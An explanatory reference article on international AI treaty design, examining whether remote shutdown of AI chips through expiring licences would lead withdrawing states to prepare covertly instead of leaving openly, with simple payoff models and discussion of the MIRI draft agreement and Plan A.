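# Would remote shutdown of AI chips turn open treaty withdrawal into covert cheating?

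## Withdrawal clauses and chips that can be switched off from abroad

Developers train and run advanced artificial intelligence on specialised chips, and a large system needs thousands of them. Because these chips are expensive physical objects that very few factories can make, most proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on tracking them. Some would also let other governments switch off a country's chips remotely. Part of the appeal is that the threat of losing its computing would make a country more reluctant to leave the agreement, but the same threat would give a country that meant to leave a reason to hide its plans.

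Suppose a government joined such an agreement five years ago and now wants to leave, because it suspects a rival of cheating or finds the limits too burdensome. The agreement permits this on a year's notice, but the country's banks, hospitals and armed forces run their AI on chips that the rival can disable. Giving notice would reveal the government's plans while the rival could still shut those chips down. The government could instead keep quiet, spend the year secretly buying other chips or working out how to break the controls on the ones it has, and announce its exit once the rival can no longer disable its AI. Secretly replacing the controlled chips or breaking their controls while still a party is covert preparation and breaches the agreement, unlike open withdrawal by formal notice.

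No such agreement exists, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of one, with fifteen articles and commentary. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the race towards AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The draft would ban the largest training runs and require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in monitored buildings. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, so the rule would apply to well-funded university laboratories as well as giant data centres.

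### What a withdrawal clause contains

The standard wording of withdrawal clauses dates from the Cold War. Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament, includes the version from that year's test ban treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Each party could withdraw, with three months' notice to the others, if it decided that extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty had jeopardised its country's supreme interest.

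The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, reuses that wording and adds to it. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) mark which words are new. Under Article X, the notice must also go to the UN Security Council and include a statement of the extraordinary events (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*). The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same clause, but it sets the notice at 90 days instead of three months and adds the convention's own Executive Council to the recipients (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, kept supreme interests as the ground for withdrawal and set the notice at six months (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*).

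The supreme-interests ground probably doesn't restrain states much. Bunn and Timerbaev read it as a real limit on the right to leave the NPT, because a party must first judge that its supreme interests are in jeopardy and then give everyone notice and reasons. But each party makes that judgment itself. An American statement to an NPT meeting, reproduced in Scoop's *NPT Cluster 3*, defends each state's sovereign right to determine what jeopardises its supreme interests, even while urging members to discourage withdrawal. Under the INF Treaty, the Congressional Research Service notes, the US president could make the determination and give notice without consulting Congress. A government that wants to leave will be able to state a justification, so the clause mainly delays its exit and exposes its intention to leave.

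That time benefits the other parties, who learn of the withdrawal while the leaving state is still bound by the rules, rather than when a new weapon appears. It also gives the parties time to bargain. When the United States announced in February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty in six months, it offered to reconsider if Russia came back into compliance, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. Suspends Compliance With INF Treaty, Gives Russia 6 Months* (2019) reported. NATO later called the interval a "final opportunity" for Russia, in a statement carried by the U.S. Department of War. The United States made a similar offer in 2020 when it gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement on observation flights, according to the announcement quoted by the European Leadership Network (2020).

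If bargaining fails, the others have some months to prepare a response, such as sanctions, new weapons of their own or an appeal to the Security Council, but the delay helps only if they use it. A working paper for the NPT's 2015 review conference, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, suggested that members could still consider how best to use the three-month notice period. It also called for any notice to be as detailed and specific as possible.

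The older clauses contain little about what a state owes after it withdraws. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a single sentence on the subject, providing that withdrawal does not affect a state's duties under other international law, in particular the 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical weapons in war. The NPT has no explicit provision on the consequences of withdrawal, as the 2015 working paper points out. Article X does not require a country that withdraws to give up its reactors or nuclear material.

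### A command, or a licence that runs out

Remote shutdown of a chip can take two forms, and they differ in what the chip's owner can do about them.

The simpler form of remote shutdown is a signed command, sent from outside, that triggers a circuit in the chip to stop it working. But the data centre belongs to the state that the others want to stop, and its engineers decide what traffic reaches the machines. They can filter out the command, or disconnect the building from outside networks and carry on training a model inside it. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a stop signal is unreliable and that the only dependable off-switch is a permission that expires.

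That permission is the operating licence, without which a controlled chip stops working. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the parts. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number and the licence issuer's public key, a number with which the chip can check the issuer's signature, and stores both in memory that the owner cannot rewrite. The issuer then signs a licence for that one chip, with a serial number and an allowance of work. Three checks follow:

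- The signature must match the key, so the owner cannot forge a licence.
- The identity number must match the chip, so the owner cannot spread one licence over a thousand chips.
- The serial number must not be lower than the last one used, so the owner cannot bring back an old licence.

A meter on the chip then deducts from the allowance, for instance by counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's operations. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows drastically until a new licence arrives. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty such mechanisms, cites a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

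A chip that runs on an expiring licence can shut down without receiving a signal. It has a built-in countdown, and the other parties let it run out by withholding the next licence. The chip needs a communication channel only for renewal, when the owner wants the message to get through. Disconnecting the chip from the network blocks a shutdown command but does not stop a licence from expiring.

A shutdown command that got through could stop a chip at once, while a refusal to renew a licence takes effect only when the current licence ends. Petrie and colleagues also suggest requiring updates to the chip's built-in software, perhaps every three months, and blocking the chip from operating without them. Withholding an update would then have the same effect as withholding a licence. On a three-month cycle, a state that gave a year's notice of withdrawal would need three or four more renewals from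 the parties it was leaving to keep its chips running until the notice period ended.

If a licence measures work, a state that powered down some of its chips would keep their unspent allowance and could use it later. Small allowances limit this saving, but the owner must renew them more often, and O'Gara and colleagues list the right size as an open question.

Whether a chip can be shut down also depends on whose signatures its licence needs. Petrie and colleagues mention licences that need a signature from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If *k* of *n* governments must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals stop a chip. In a group of five, one refusal is enough if all must sign. If any one signature will do, all five must refuse, so a country that leaves the treaty can keep its chips running as long as one member still signs for it. The designers could also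 let an unlicensed chip keep doing a basic set of harmless tasks, so the shutdown need not be total.

### What the draft agreement would do to a leaver

Article VII of the MIRI draft obliges parties to accept continuous verification of how they use the chips in every covered cluster. The possible methods range from inspectors and tamper-proof cameras to measurements of power use. Paragraph 1(d) adds mechanisms on the chip itself, including remote deactivation that would "allow the Executive Council to disable chips if compliance cannot be verified". The agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would choose among these methods, so the draft could well be implemented without remote shutdown. Paragraph 3, however, requires chips to be off whenever the inspectorate judges that it cannot get enough assurance about what they are doing, and inspectors or another approved method must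 confirm that they stay off.

Under paragraph 1(d), a failure of verification triggers remote deactivation, but notice of withdrawal does not. As written, the text would give the Executive Council no ground to disable a state's chips if that state announced its withdrawal and continued to admit inspectors.

The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China. It takes proactive decisions only by consensus, and either member can veto the inspectorate, so neither could lawfully disable the other's chips by command without the other's agreement. Every other country lacks that protection. If chips needed operating licences and each renewal counted as a council decision, either power might be able to stop the other's chips by withholding consent. The draft leaves open whether renewals would count, which arguably determines whether the two countries that matter most could threaten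 each other with a shutdown.

Article XV governs withdrawal and goes much further than the treaties it is modelled on. It keeps their usual ground for leaving, that extraordinary events have jeopardized a state's supreme interests. The notice period is 12 months, compared with three in the NPT and six in the INF Treaty, though Scher and colleagues point out that the Outer Space Treaty also requires a year. A withdrawing state must notify the inspectorate, but the draft doesn't require it to give reasons.

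During those 12 months, the withdrawing party must cooperate while the other parties certify that, once outside the agreement, it will be unable to train or deploy AI above the agreement's limits. It must move all its covered chip clusters, and assets such as advanced chip-making equipment, out of its territory to holders the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, if credible evidence appears that it is working towards superintelligence, the other parties may take what the draft calls protective actions, which range from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware.

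Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go further than any they could readily find in past withdrawal clauses. They argue that one country leaving to race for superintelligence might lead others to follow, and that ordinary penalties may not be enough, just as sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the NPT. Other parts of the draft also guard against withdrawal. Article VI would let the council cap chip production so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave, and transfers of chip-making equipment would depend partly on the risk of the buyer withdrawing. The commentary also raises the possibility of stronger barriers, including mutual kill switches, which the draft leaves out.

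Read together, the two articles make remote shutdown a backstop. A withdrawing state that follows Article XV gives up its chips itself within the year. One that gives notice but refuses to surrender them will probably have to shut the inspectors out at some point. Its compliance could then not be verified, which would give the council grounds to disable the chips, at least if the withdrawing state has no veto. Remote shutdown would let the other states enforce the surrender without sending soldiers. Striking paragraph 1(d) from the draft would therefore still leave a withdrawing state with the duty to give up its chips, and with much of its motive for preparing in secret.

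### How close the hardware is

Nobody could rely on chips now in use to enforce any of this against a determined state. Scher and colleagues concede that current technology probably has security holes that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring. Until the technology matures, they would station people on site or keep the chips switched off. They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

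Ansari rates both built-in off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development, which on the survey's scale means technically plausible but without a working prototype. Remote disablement gets the lowest grade for political feasibility, "speculative", because many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage. Ansari cites an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the new chips, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread enough. If the firms began at the end of 2026, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, five and a half to eight years later.

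Some of the technology needed for remote shutdown already exists. The H100 has counters that track its operations, and it checks the signature on its built-in software when it starts. Intel sells licences that unlock features on chips customers already have. Space on the chip is not much of an obstacle. Ansari describes a design that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt a piece of essential circuitry. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

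The hard part is protecting the shutdown mechanism from the chip's owner, who may attack it in a laboratory, possibly with a government's budget. Chip security has mostly protected owners and users from outsiders, as O'Gara and colleagues explain, and they call research on licensing for AI chips nascent. Meanwhile, a large stock of chips without any such mechanism is building up, and it will keep growing while the technology is developed.

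Work published since Ansari's survey in April 2026 gives little reason to expect remote shutdown sooner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which four include kill switches and three include licensing of this type. Its own last resort is a cruder method, which is to keep every chip in a monitored facility where someone can cut power to the whole building from a single point. This needs no new chip hardware, but it needs access to the building, which a departing state could refuse.

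The mechanism closest to deployment reports a chip's location but cannot shut the chip down. In August, *The Closing Window* (2026) still described on-chip location tracking as something governments could require in the next generation of chips. The US Congress is considering a form of it in the Chip Security Act, mainly to catch smugglers. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The version of the bill a House committee passed in March would give the government up to a year to require some security mechanism for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic inspections would count as one.

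The US chip industry's trade association has resisted even tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Nvidia's representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia is probably right that it can track a chip's location, but making a chip that a foreign government can shut down while it sits in a building its owner controls is much harder.

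## The argument that a shutdown threat makes states cheat before they leave

If engineers solved that problem, no large group of AI chips could run without a licence, and owners could not forge one. A state leaving the agreement would then face a danger that states leaving the INF Treaty did not, because the other parties could shut down its chips before its withdrawal took effect. Supporters of remote shutdown see this as a reason for states to stay, but it may also give states that decide to leave a reason to do so secretly.

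### From notice to secrecy

A state that gave notice of withdrawal would warn the other parties while they could still switch off its chips. They would have good reason to do so, because a state that leaves an AI agreement probably wants to do something the agreement forbids, and its rivals would prefer it to try without working chips. Some designs are intended to allow this response. In the commentary on their draft, Scher and colleagues describe a licensing scheme, which they did not adopt, in which the other countries could disable a withdrawing country's chips by refusing to keep approving its licences.

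A similar threat is central to Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, as Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes the plan's "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", under which the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. This is meant to make progress reversible, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had built since the deal began.

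A government that expected to lose its chips this way would want to finish its covert preparation before announcing its withdrawal. Once it had enough computing power that was safe from a shutdown by others, it could safely give notice.

By then the state might see no point in announcing its withdrawal. An announcement would prompt the other parties to drop their restraints and look for what it had built. If it stayed in the agreement on paper, they would remain restricted while it was free. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, worry about this outcome in a ruleset-based agreement, where the chips themselves block forbidden work under rules that no single state can change. A state that found a flaw affecting very many chips could become the only one free of the rules. Even after the others caught it, they might need a long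 time to free their own chips, while its lead grew. Aarne and Petrie think the risk of falling so far behind could alone make such agreements unacceptable to many key states.

If this argument is right, the shutdown switch would take away the main benefit of a withdrawal clause, which is that the other parties get months of warning and a chance to bargain. They would instead learn of the exit from their spies, or by discovering an AI system that they could not shut down.

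Each part of this argument has been published, but nobody seems to have combined them, so the version above is a reconstruction. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, probably comes closest. Finke argues that a government will want a plausible way out because its view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and that a party is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty. But Finke assumes throughout that the parties cannot halt each other's AI development, so never applies the point to remote shutdown.

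Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, discusses a switch controlled by a rival. Nuclear forces can keep the peace because enough of them would survive a first strike. Friedman objects that Plan A's data centres would have no such protection, and would be valuable economic hostages that their owners might feel they had to use before they lost them. That could lead to seizure, sabotage, or hurried destruction during a false alarm. A government might do these things in a crisis, with hours to decide, but if it had a year, the same fear might lead it to prepare covertly.

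### What a worried state may do openly

A government can take some precautions against a shutdown without cheating. It could make sure its hospitals can work without AI, or move some services to clusters small enough that the agreement doesn't monitor them. It could also refuse to let its armed forces depend on anything a rival can disable. The other parties can see this kind of hedging happen, so they lose little warning.

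Building chips without the controls is harder to classify, because whether it counted as hedging would depend on the agreement's text. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave a ruleset-based agreement by making uncontrolled ones again, and that this would give the other parties time to react. The MIRI draft, however, lists new chips made without the required security features among the violations that a whistleblower might report.

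Covert preparation would violate several provisions of that draft. Parties must declare their chip clusters, and the draft restricts research that would endanger verification. Article X also bars them from using deliberate concealment to hinder one another's satellites and other means of gathering intelligence. A secret data centre would therefore breach the agreement even before anyone trained a forbidden model in it.

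In practice the two will be hard to tell apart, especially in research. Aarne and Petrie describe a continuum from private work on ways to compromise the chips to a secret data centre training a forbidden model. They also want independent security researchers to attack sample chips, since that is how manufacturers find flaws. A government laboratory could do this work, report most of what it found, and keep one serious flaw secret. It might wait years to use that flaw, until the government wanted to leave the treaty. Inspectors would have very little to find, because the preparation would consist only of a few people knowing about the flaw.

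### A model of the choice

Whether secrecy pays depends on how likely a shutdown is, how likely the other parties are to catch a cheat, and what they would then do. The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A government can stay in the agreement, withdraw openly or prepare covertly. Five quantities matter:

- *V* is the value of being outside the agreement with working chips.
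- *v* is the value of being outside without them.
- *s* is the chance that notice brings a shutdown.
- *d* is the chance that the others catch covert preparation, in which case the state loses its chips.
- *P* is the penalty for cheating, on top of the lost chips.

The expected values of the two ways out are:

Open withdrawal = (1 − *s*)*V* + *sv*

Covert preparation = (1 − *d*)*V* + *d*(*v* − *P*)

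Compared with the full value *V*, open withdrawal loses *s*(*V* − *v*) on average and covert preparation loses *d*(*V* − *v* + *P*). Secrecy therefore pays better when

*d* < *s*(*V* − *v*) / (*V* − *v* + *P*)

Let *V* be 100, *v* 20 and *P* 40. The government thinks that giving notice would lead to a shutdown nine times in ten (*s* = 0.9) and that the other parties would catch a secret effort four times in ten (*d* = 0.4). Open withdrawal is then worth 10 + 18 = 28, and covert preparation 60 − 8 = 52. The two are equal when *d* is 72/120, or 0.6, so the government will prefer secrecy as long as it puts the chance of getting caught below 60 per cent.

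Without the switch, open withdrawal is worth the full 100, assuming the state loses no chips in any other way by leaving. Any government that values membership at less than 100 will leave, and will give notice because hiding would gain it nothing.

With the switch in place, the best exit is worth only 52. A government that values membership at 70 would have left before but now stays, as supporters of remote shutdown want. One that values membership at 40 would also have left, with a year's warning. It still leaves, but prepares in secret first. In this example, the switch deters every government that values membership between 52 and 100 from leaving, and leads those that value it below 52 to prepare in secret.

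Better detection removes the second effect. If *d* rises to 0.7, covert preparation is worth only 16, and open withdrawal, still worth 28, is again the better option. Governments that value membership below 28 will give notice, and the rest will stay. So the argument holds only if detection is fairly poor, or if governments at least believe it is.

The next table shows what happens when one number changes and the others keep their original values.

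| Change | Open withdrawal | Covert preparation | Secrecy pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 52 | 0.60 |
| Detection likelier (*d* = 0.7) | 28 | 16 | 0.60 |
| Shutdown less likely (*s* = 0.5) | 60 | 52 | 0.33 |
| No added penalty (*P* = 0) | 28 | 68 | 0.90 |
| Heavier penalty (*P* = 120) | 28 | 20 | 0.36 |
| Working chips worth more (*V* = 200) | 38 | 112 | 0.74 |

If a state would lose its chips for leaving openly and only its chips for cheating, it may as well cheat unless the other states are at least as likely to catch it as to punish an open exit. A much heavier penalty for cheating would solve this. But the harshest measures in the MIRI draft, up to military strikes, would also apply to a state that had left openly and was working towards superintelligence. If a government planned to work towards superintelligence anyway, *P* might be quite small.

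The model makes secrecy look more attractive than it is because it leaves out the burden of preparing. In the basic example, preparation would have to reduce the state's payoff by 24, nearly a quarter of the value of being outside the treaty with working chips, before open withdrawal became the better choice. Building a hidden data centre might well reduce it that much, but quietly keeping a software flaw probably would not.

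The published estimates do not quite measure *d*. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes an estimate that a covert project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of victory in the Plan A scenario. But victory there requires the project both to stay hidden and to progress fast enough, whereas a state that only wants to survive a shutdown needs a supply of working chips. By contrast, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden computing is the first part of enforcement to fail.

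### How published models treat cheating

Aarne and Petrie have a model of their own, in which each of two powers either keeps to the agreement or covertly violates it. It has no option of leaving by notice. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Cooperation is stable when

*U*(*W*) × (1 − *P*(doom)) × *P*(*W*|*D*) < 1

Here *U*(*W*) is the value of winning the race, *P*(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and *P*(*W*|*D*) is the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, cheating is worthwhile only for a government that thinks it has at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie find it plausible that quick detection would keep the chance well below that. They expect it to be higher in a ruleset-based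 agreement, because the victim's chips would still be under control when it discovered the cheating.

Unlike the three-option model, their model includes the possibility that leaving might start a race that ends badly for everyone. A government that feared this would value being outside less. If *V* fell from 100 to 60, the tipping point would fall from 0.6 to 0.45, and the government would also be more inclined to stay. The argument therefore applies most strongly to governments that think the danger is exaggerated, and some government may well come to think so during an agreement lasting decades.

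Gan's model adds the passage of time. Two countries pause their most advanced AI work, but their stocks of computing keep growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a country that secretly breaks it needs to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's worked example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. The leader therefore has less time to respond and must monitor more closely to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring would postpone that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out the agreement from the start.

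These figures come from an illustrative calibration, so the exact months mean little, but the direction seems right. A level of detection that deterred cheating in an agreement's first year might not be enough in its third, which makes it harder to rely on detection to keep states withdrawing openly. The three-option model gives a similar result if economies come to depend more on AI. Doubling the value of being outside the agreement with working chips, as in the last row of the table, raises the required chance of detection from 60 to 74 per cent.

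### Twelve months' notice and three months of power

A state that gives notice could also lose the use of its chips months before its withdrawal takes effect. Aarne and Petrie, too, suggest software updates that last three months, while the MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. If the other states refuse to sign the next update, the chips would stop with nine months of the notice period left if the state gave notice the day after an update, or almost at once if it gave notice just before one was due.

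For those nine months the state would still be a party, with inspectors in its buildings and every limit in force, but have no working chips. If the agreement's text left each renewal to the other parties' discretion, they might not have broken it. Aarne and Petrie think the earliest versions of the software might need replacing every month, so that engineers can fix flaws quickly. The state would then remain a party without working chips for at least 11 months.

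A shorter notice period would narrow the gap. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken, so that the parties have time to stay ahead of an outsider that starts building one. Only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study by Koremenos and Nau had notice periods shorter than four months. With a three-month update, a state that timed its notice well would be without chips for one month instead of nine, but the other parties would get a third of the warning they would have under the MIRI draft.

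The designers could instead make each update last longer than the notice period. A state could then give notice just after an update and keep its chips running until it had left. But a state caught cheating could also keep its chips running for longer, and flaws in the software would take longer to fix. Because both cases depend on the same expiry date, an agreement cannot easily shut down cheats quickly while giving honest leavers more time.

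### When the escaped state holds a key

In some designs, a leaving state could turn off everyone else's chips as well as keep its own running. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, a small group of "approvers", probably the major powers, must all sign each update. Aarne and Petrie warn that an approver that had found a way around the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign updates for the others. The others' chips would then lock down within one update cycle, while that approver's chips kept working.

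It could claim to object to some detail in the new rules and use the other parties' computing as leverage while it negotiated, without admitting to anything. This makes successful preparation worth more than a safe exit. If the leverage raised the value of success from 100 to 120, covert preparation in the basic example would be worth 64 instead of 52, and the tipping point would rise from 0.6 to about 0.66. Even a government with no wish to leave would have a reason to prepare, since another approver might do so first.

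Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers extend the current update when they cannot all agree on a new one. If an extension needs two of three approvers, any two can still coerce the third by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, no approver can be coerced this way, but one could secretly extend an old, looser set of rules for some of its own data centres after agreeing to a stricter one. It could also extend its own chips' updates after giving notice of withdrawal. The shutdown threat would then no longer work against the major powers, although their chips would keep enforcing the existing rules.

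Ansari's broader objection is that remote disablement concentrates authority in "a single point of geopolitical leverage", which other governments could use in quarrels unrelated to AI. Some proposals would spread this authority across several jurisdictions, but Ansari finds that nobody has worked them out in detail. Even a well-drafted rule might not reassure a suspicious government. Aarne and Petrie note that if one bloc built the licensing mechanism for another bloc's chips, it could deliberately leave flaws that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

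The threat of a shutdown can give even governments that are content with the agreement a motive to prepare covertly. A government might value membership at 60 while its chips work and at 20 if somebody switches them off. In the basic example, covert preparation is worth 52, so this government will stay loyal as long as it puts the chance of a shutdown below one in five. If its estimate rises above that, perhaps because of a dispute over trade or territory, preparing in secret becomes the better choice.

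Some governments would foresee all this and never join. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before one side shuts down the other's chips and provokes retaliation. Countries would hesitate to sign a deal if failed negotiations could wipe out a growing part of their economies. If such a procedure also required talks after a notice of withdrawal, and let the other members shut down the chips only if those talks failed, a government might put *s* well below 0.9 and decide that leaving openly was worth the risk.

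### The same incentive without a switch

The best objection to blaming the switch is that the duty to give up chips in Article XV of the MIRI draft would create the same incentive to cheat without a switch. A state that obeyed would be certain to lose its chips, so in the model *s* would be 1 and open withdrawal would be worth 20. Cheating secretly would then be better than leaving openly at any chance of detection below 0.67, which is a slightly stronger incentive to cheat than the switch produces in the basic example.

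This shows that the argument applies to any punishment for leaving. A state that expects to lose its computing power after giving notice has a reason to hide, whether the loss comes from an expired licence, a duty to surrender the chips, or a missile strike.

But these threats are not equally believable. Surrendering the chips requires months of cooperation from the departing state, which could refuse. The others would have to either accept the refusal or use sanctions or force against a country that might have nuclear weapons. If the departing government thinks they would get the chips only half the time, open withdrawal is worth 60 and covert preparation 52, so it gives notice and accepts the risk that the others will act. A reliable shutdown switch raises *s* back to 0.9 and lowers the value of open withdrawal to 28, so the same government prepares in secret.

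Removing the switch while keeping Article XV would therefore help only to the extent that governments doubted anyone would enforce the surrender, and the draft is obviously meant to prevent that doubt. An agreement with no surrender duty could still frighten its members into secrecy if it gave their rivals a reliable way to turn off their chips.

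## The argument that a shutdown threat keeps states in

A government that fears a shutdown of its chips might prepare in secret, but it might also decide to stay in the agreement. People who want barriers to withdrawal are counting on it to stay. They think the collapse of an AI agreement would be so dangerous that a state should end up worse off if it leaves, with or without notice.

Part of the danger of a deal breaking down comes from the computing power that accumulates while it lasts. In its discussion of Plan A, Forethought warns that the race to superintelligence after a breakdown would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had signed. How much this matters depends on the risk of human extinction without a deal. If that risk is already 99 per cent, even a race a hundred times faster can hardly raise it. If it is 10 per cent, and a shortage of computing power would otherwise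 have kept progress slow, a breakdown could raise it far more.

One of Plan A's writers considers the breakdown of a deal a bigger and more underrated risk than a covert project (*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*). On that view, a shutdown switch that prevented some breakdowns could be worth having even if it led to a few more covert projects. But the two risks overlap, because the discovery of a covert project might well end the deal.

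### Barriers to withdrawal

Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal, and suggest several that go beyond their draft. American and Chinese officials could install mutual kill switches in the covered clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's. Manufacturers could build hardware locks into all new AI chips, which would need continuing approval from several parties. The parties could also move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. Moving the infrastructure needs no new chip technology, and Plan A does something similar with its data centres in Mongolia.

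The draft adopts neither a kill switch nor a lock. Either side could trigger a kill switch on its own, and the damage would be permanent, so a country that withdrew could also destroy the other side's chips. With a lock, the other parties could start approving licences again if the withdrawing country changed its mind.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) leaves approval by several independent parties to future work. It also suggests licences that permit only particular models or workloads, which would let the other parties stop a departing state's research without disrupting its hospitals. Even in the basic version, a chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of data to get a licence, and the owner of a data centre with no outside connections may worry that other data could leave with it.

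Scher and colleagues announced their draft on an online forum in November 2025. One reader called the withdrawal terms undercooked and asked what superpower would agree to shoot itself in the foot. A member of the team replied that neither refusing to sign nor withdrawing would be very attractive. The team member expected the agreement to come about only if some world leaders were already quite worried about superintelligence, and expected those leaders to work to keep AI infrastructure away from outsiders. A country inside the agreement could get chips to run existing AI models, while a country outside would either go without or risk having the coalition disrupt its AI work. The team member attributed these incentives more to the overall situation than to the draft's wording, and admitted having little confidence in the particular withdrawal terms because the team had no special expertise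 in that subject.

The reply is fairly convincing about governments that remain worried about AI, but those governments are unlikely to want to leave. The barriers are meant for a government that has stopped worrying, perhaps after an election, or that has come to fear a rival more than it fears AI. In addition, the choice in the reply is between staying in the treaty with chips and leaving without them, but a state that prepares covertly hopes to leave and still have chips.

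Another participant in the same discussion reported that agreements like this one often broke down in several wargames they had run, and strongly favoured making such agreements harder to leave. Finke gives a reason to expect breakdowns when the parties cannot stop each other's chips. The great powers would then face only minor material pressures to comply, and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth most to a state that expects to keep gaining from trade, and Finke is uncertain whether states with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with states that lack it. Finke therefore calls it the "more favorable scenario" when the parties to an agreement hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure.

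A state might even want others to hold such a key, because it would make the state's own promises easier to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use advanced AI to strike first. Under one mechanism, it would hand valuable resources to third parties and forfeit them if it broke its word. Under another, important American assets would be automatically destroyed or locked if an American first strike were detected. A kill switch held by a rival would work in much the same way, since a state that broke its promise could lose the use of its chips. But the paper judges it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today, and far from obvious that it should.

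### Rules that no state can change alone

A kill switch deters a state only if the state believes somebody would use it. In the ruleset-based agreements that Aarne and Petrie describe, nobody has to decide to punish a state that leaves, because the chips automatically block forbidden work. A chip might, for instance, block the training of any model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. New rules would take effect on the chip only if all the members, or a large fraction of them, had signed the update.

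A government could therefore announce its withdrawal while its chips were still restricted by the old rules. Under a verification-based agreement, where chips only report what they are doing, the same government could use all of them for forbidden work that day. Aarne and Petrie worry that when such an agreement ended, every member would have a large stock of unrestricted computing and could immediately use it for training methods or uses of AI that the agreement had banned as dangerous. A ruleset would prevent this sudden race.

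The other members could also slow down a state that tries to leave gradually by making its own uncontrolled chips. As Aarne and Petrie, writing in 2025, point out, no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and the members could deliberately spread the supply chain so that no single state or bloc ever did. A state that wanted to leave would then need help from a country that was staying.

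In a verification-based agreement, a government could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and blame smugglers for their disappearance. Rules built into the chips would still block forbidden work wherever the chips were, so the government would have to break the controls as well as hide the chips.

Aarne and Petrie also think a lasting ruleset could make war less likely. A country with strong armed forces that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military advantage before losing it. If the rules guaranteed the country a continuing say over how AI is used, it would have less reason to act early. A trusted international body could offer the same guarantee, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find one all the major powers would trust with that much authority. They propose that the chips' own mechanisms serve as the trusted third party.

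The rules are hard to write because a chip can count operations, but whether a computation is dangerous often depends on what somebody later does with the result. As a compromise, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the chips block the most dangerous kinds of training outright and that states share test results for other powerful models. A departing state could stop sharing results at any time, so only the block on training would bind it.

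### A veto over each other's computing

Remote shutdown can also give a weaker state a reason to stay. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by withholding operating licences. They don't expect anyone to use it regularly. It is meant to give states that are behind in AI some leverage to press the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

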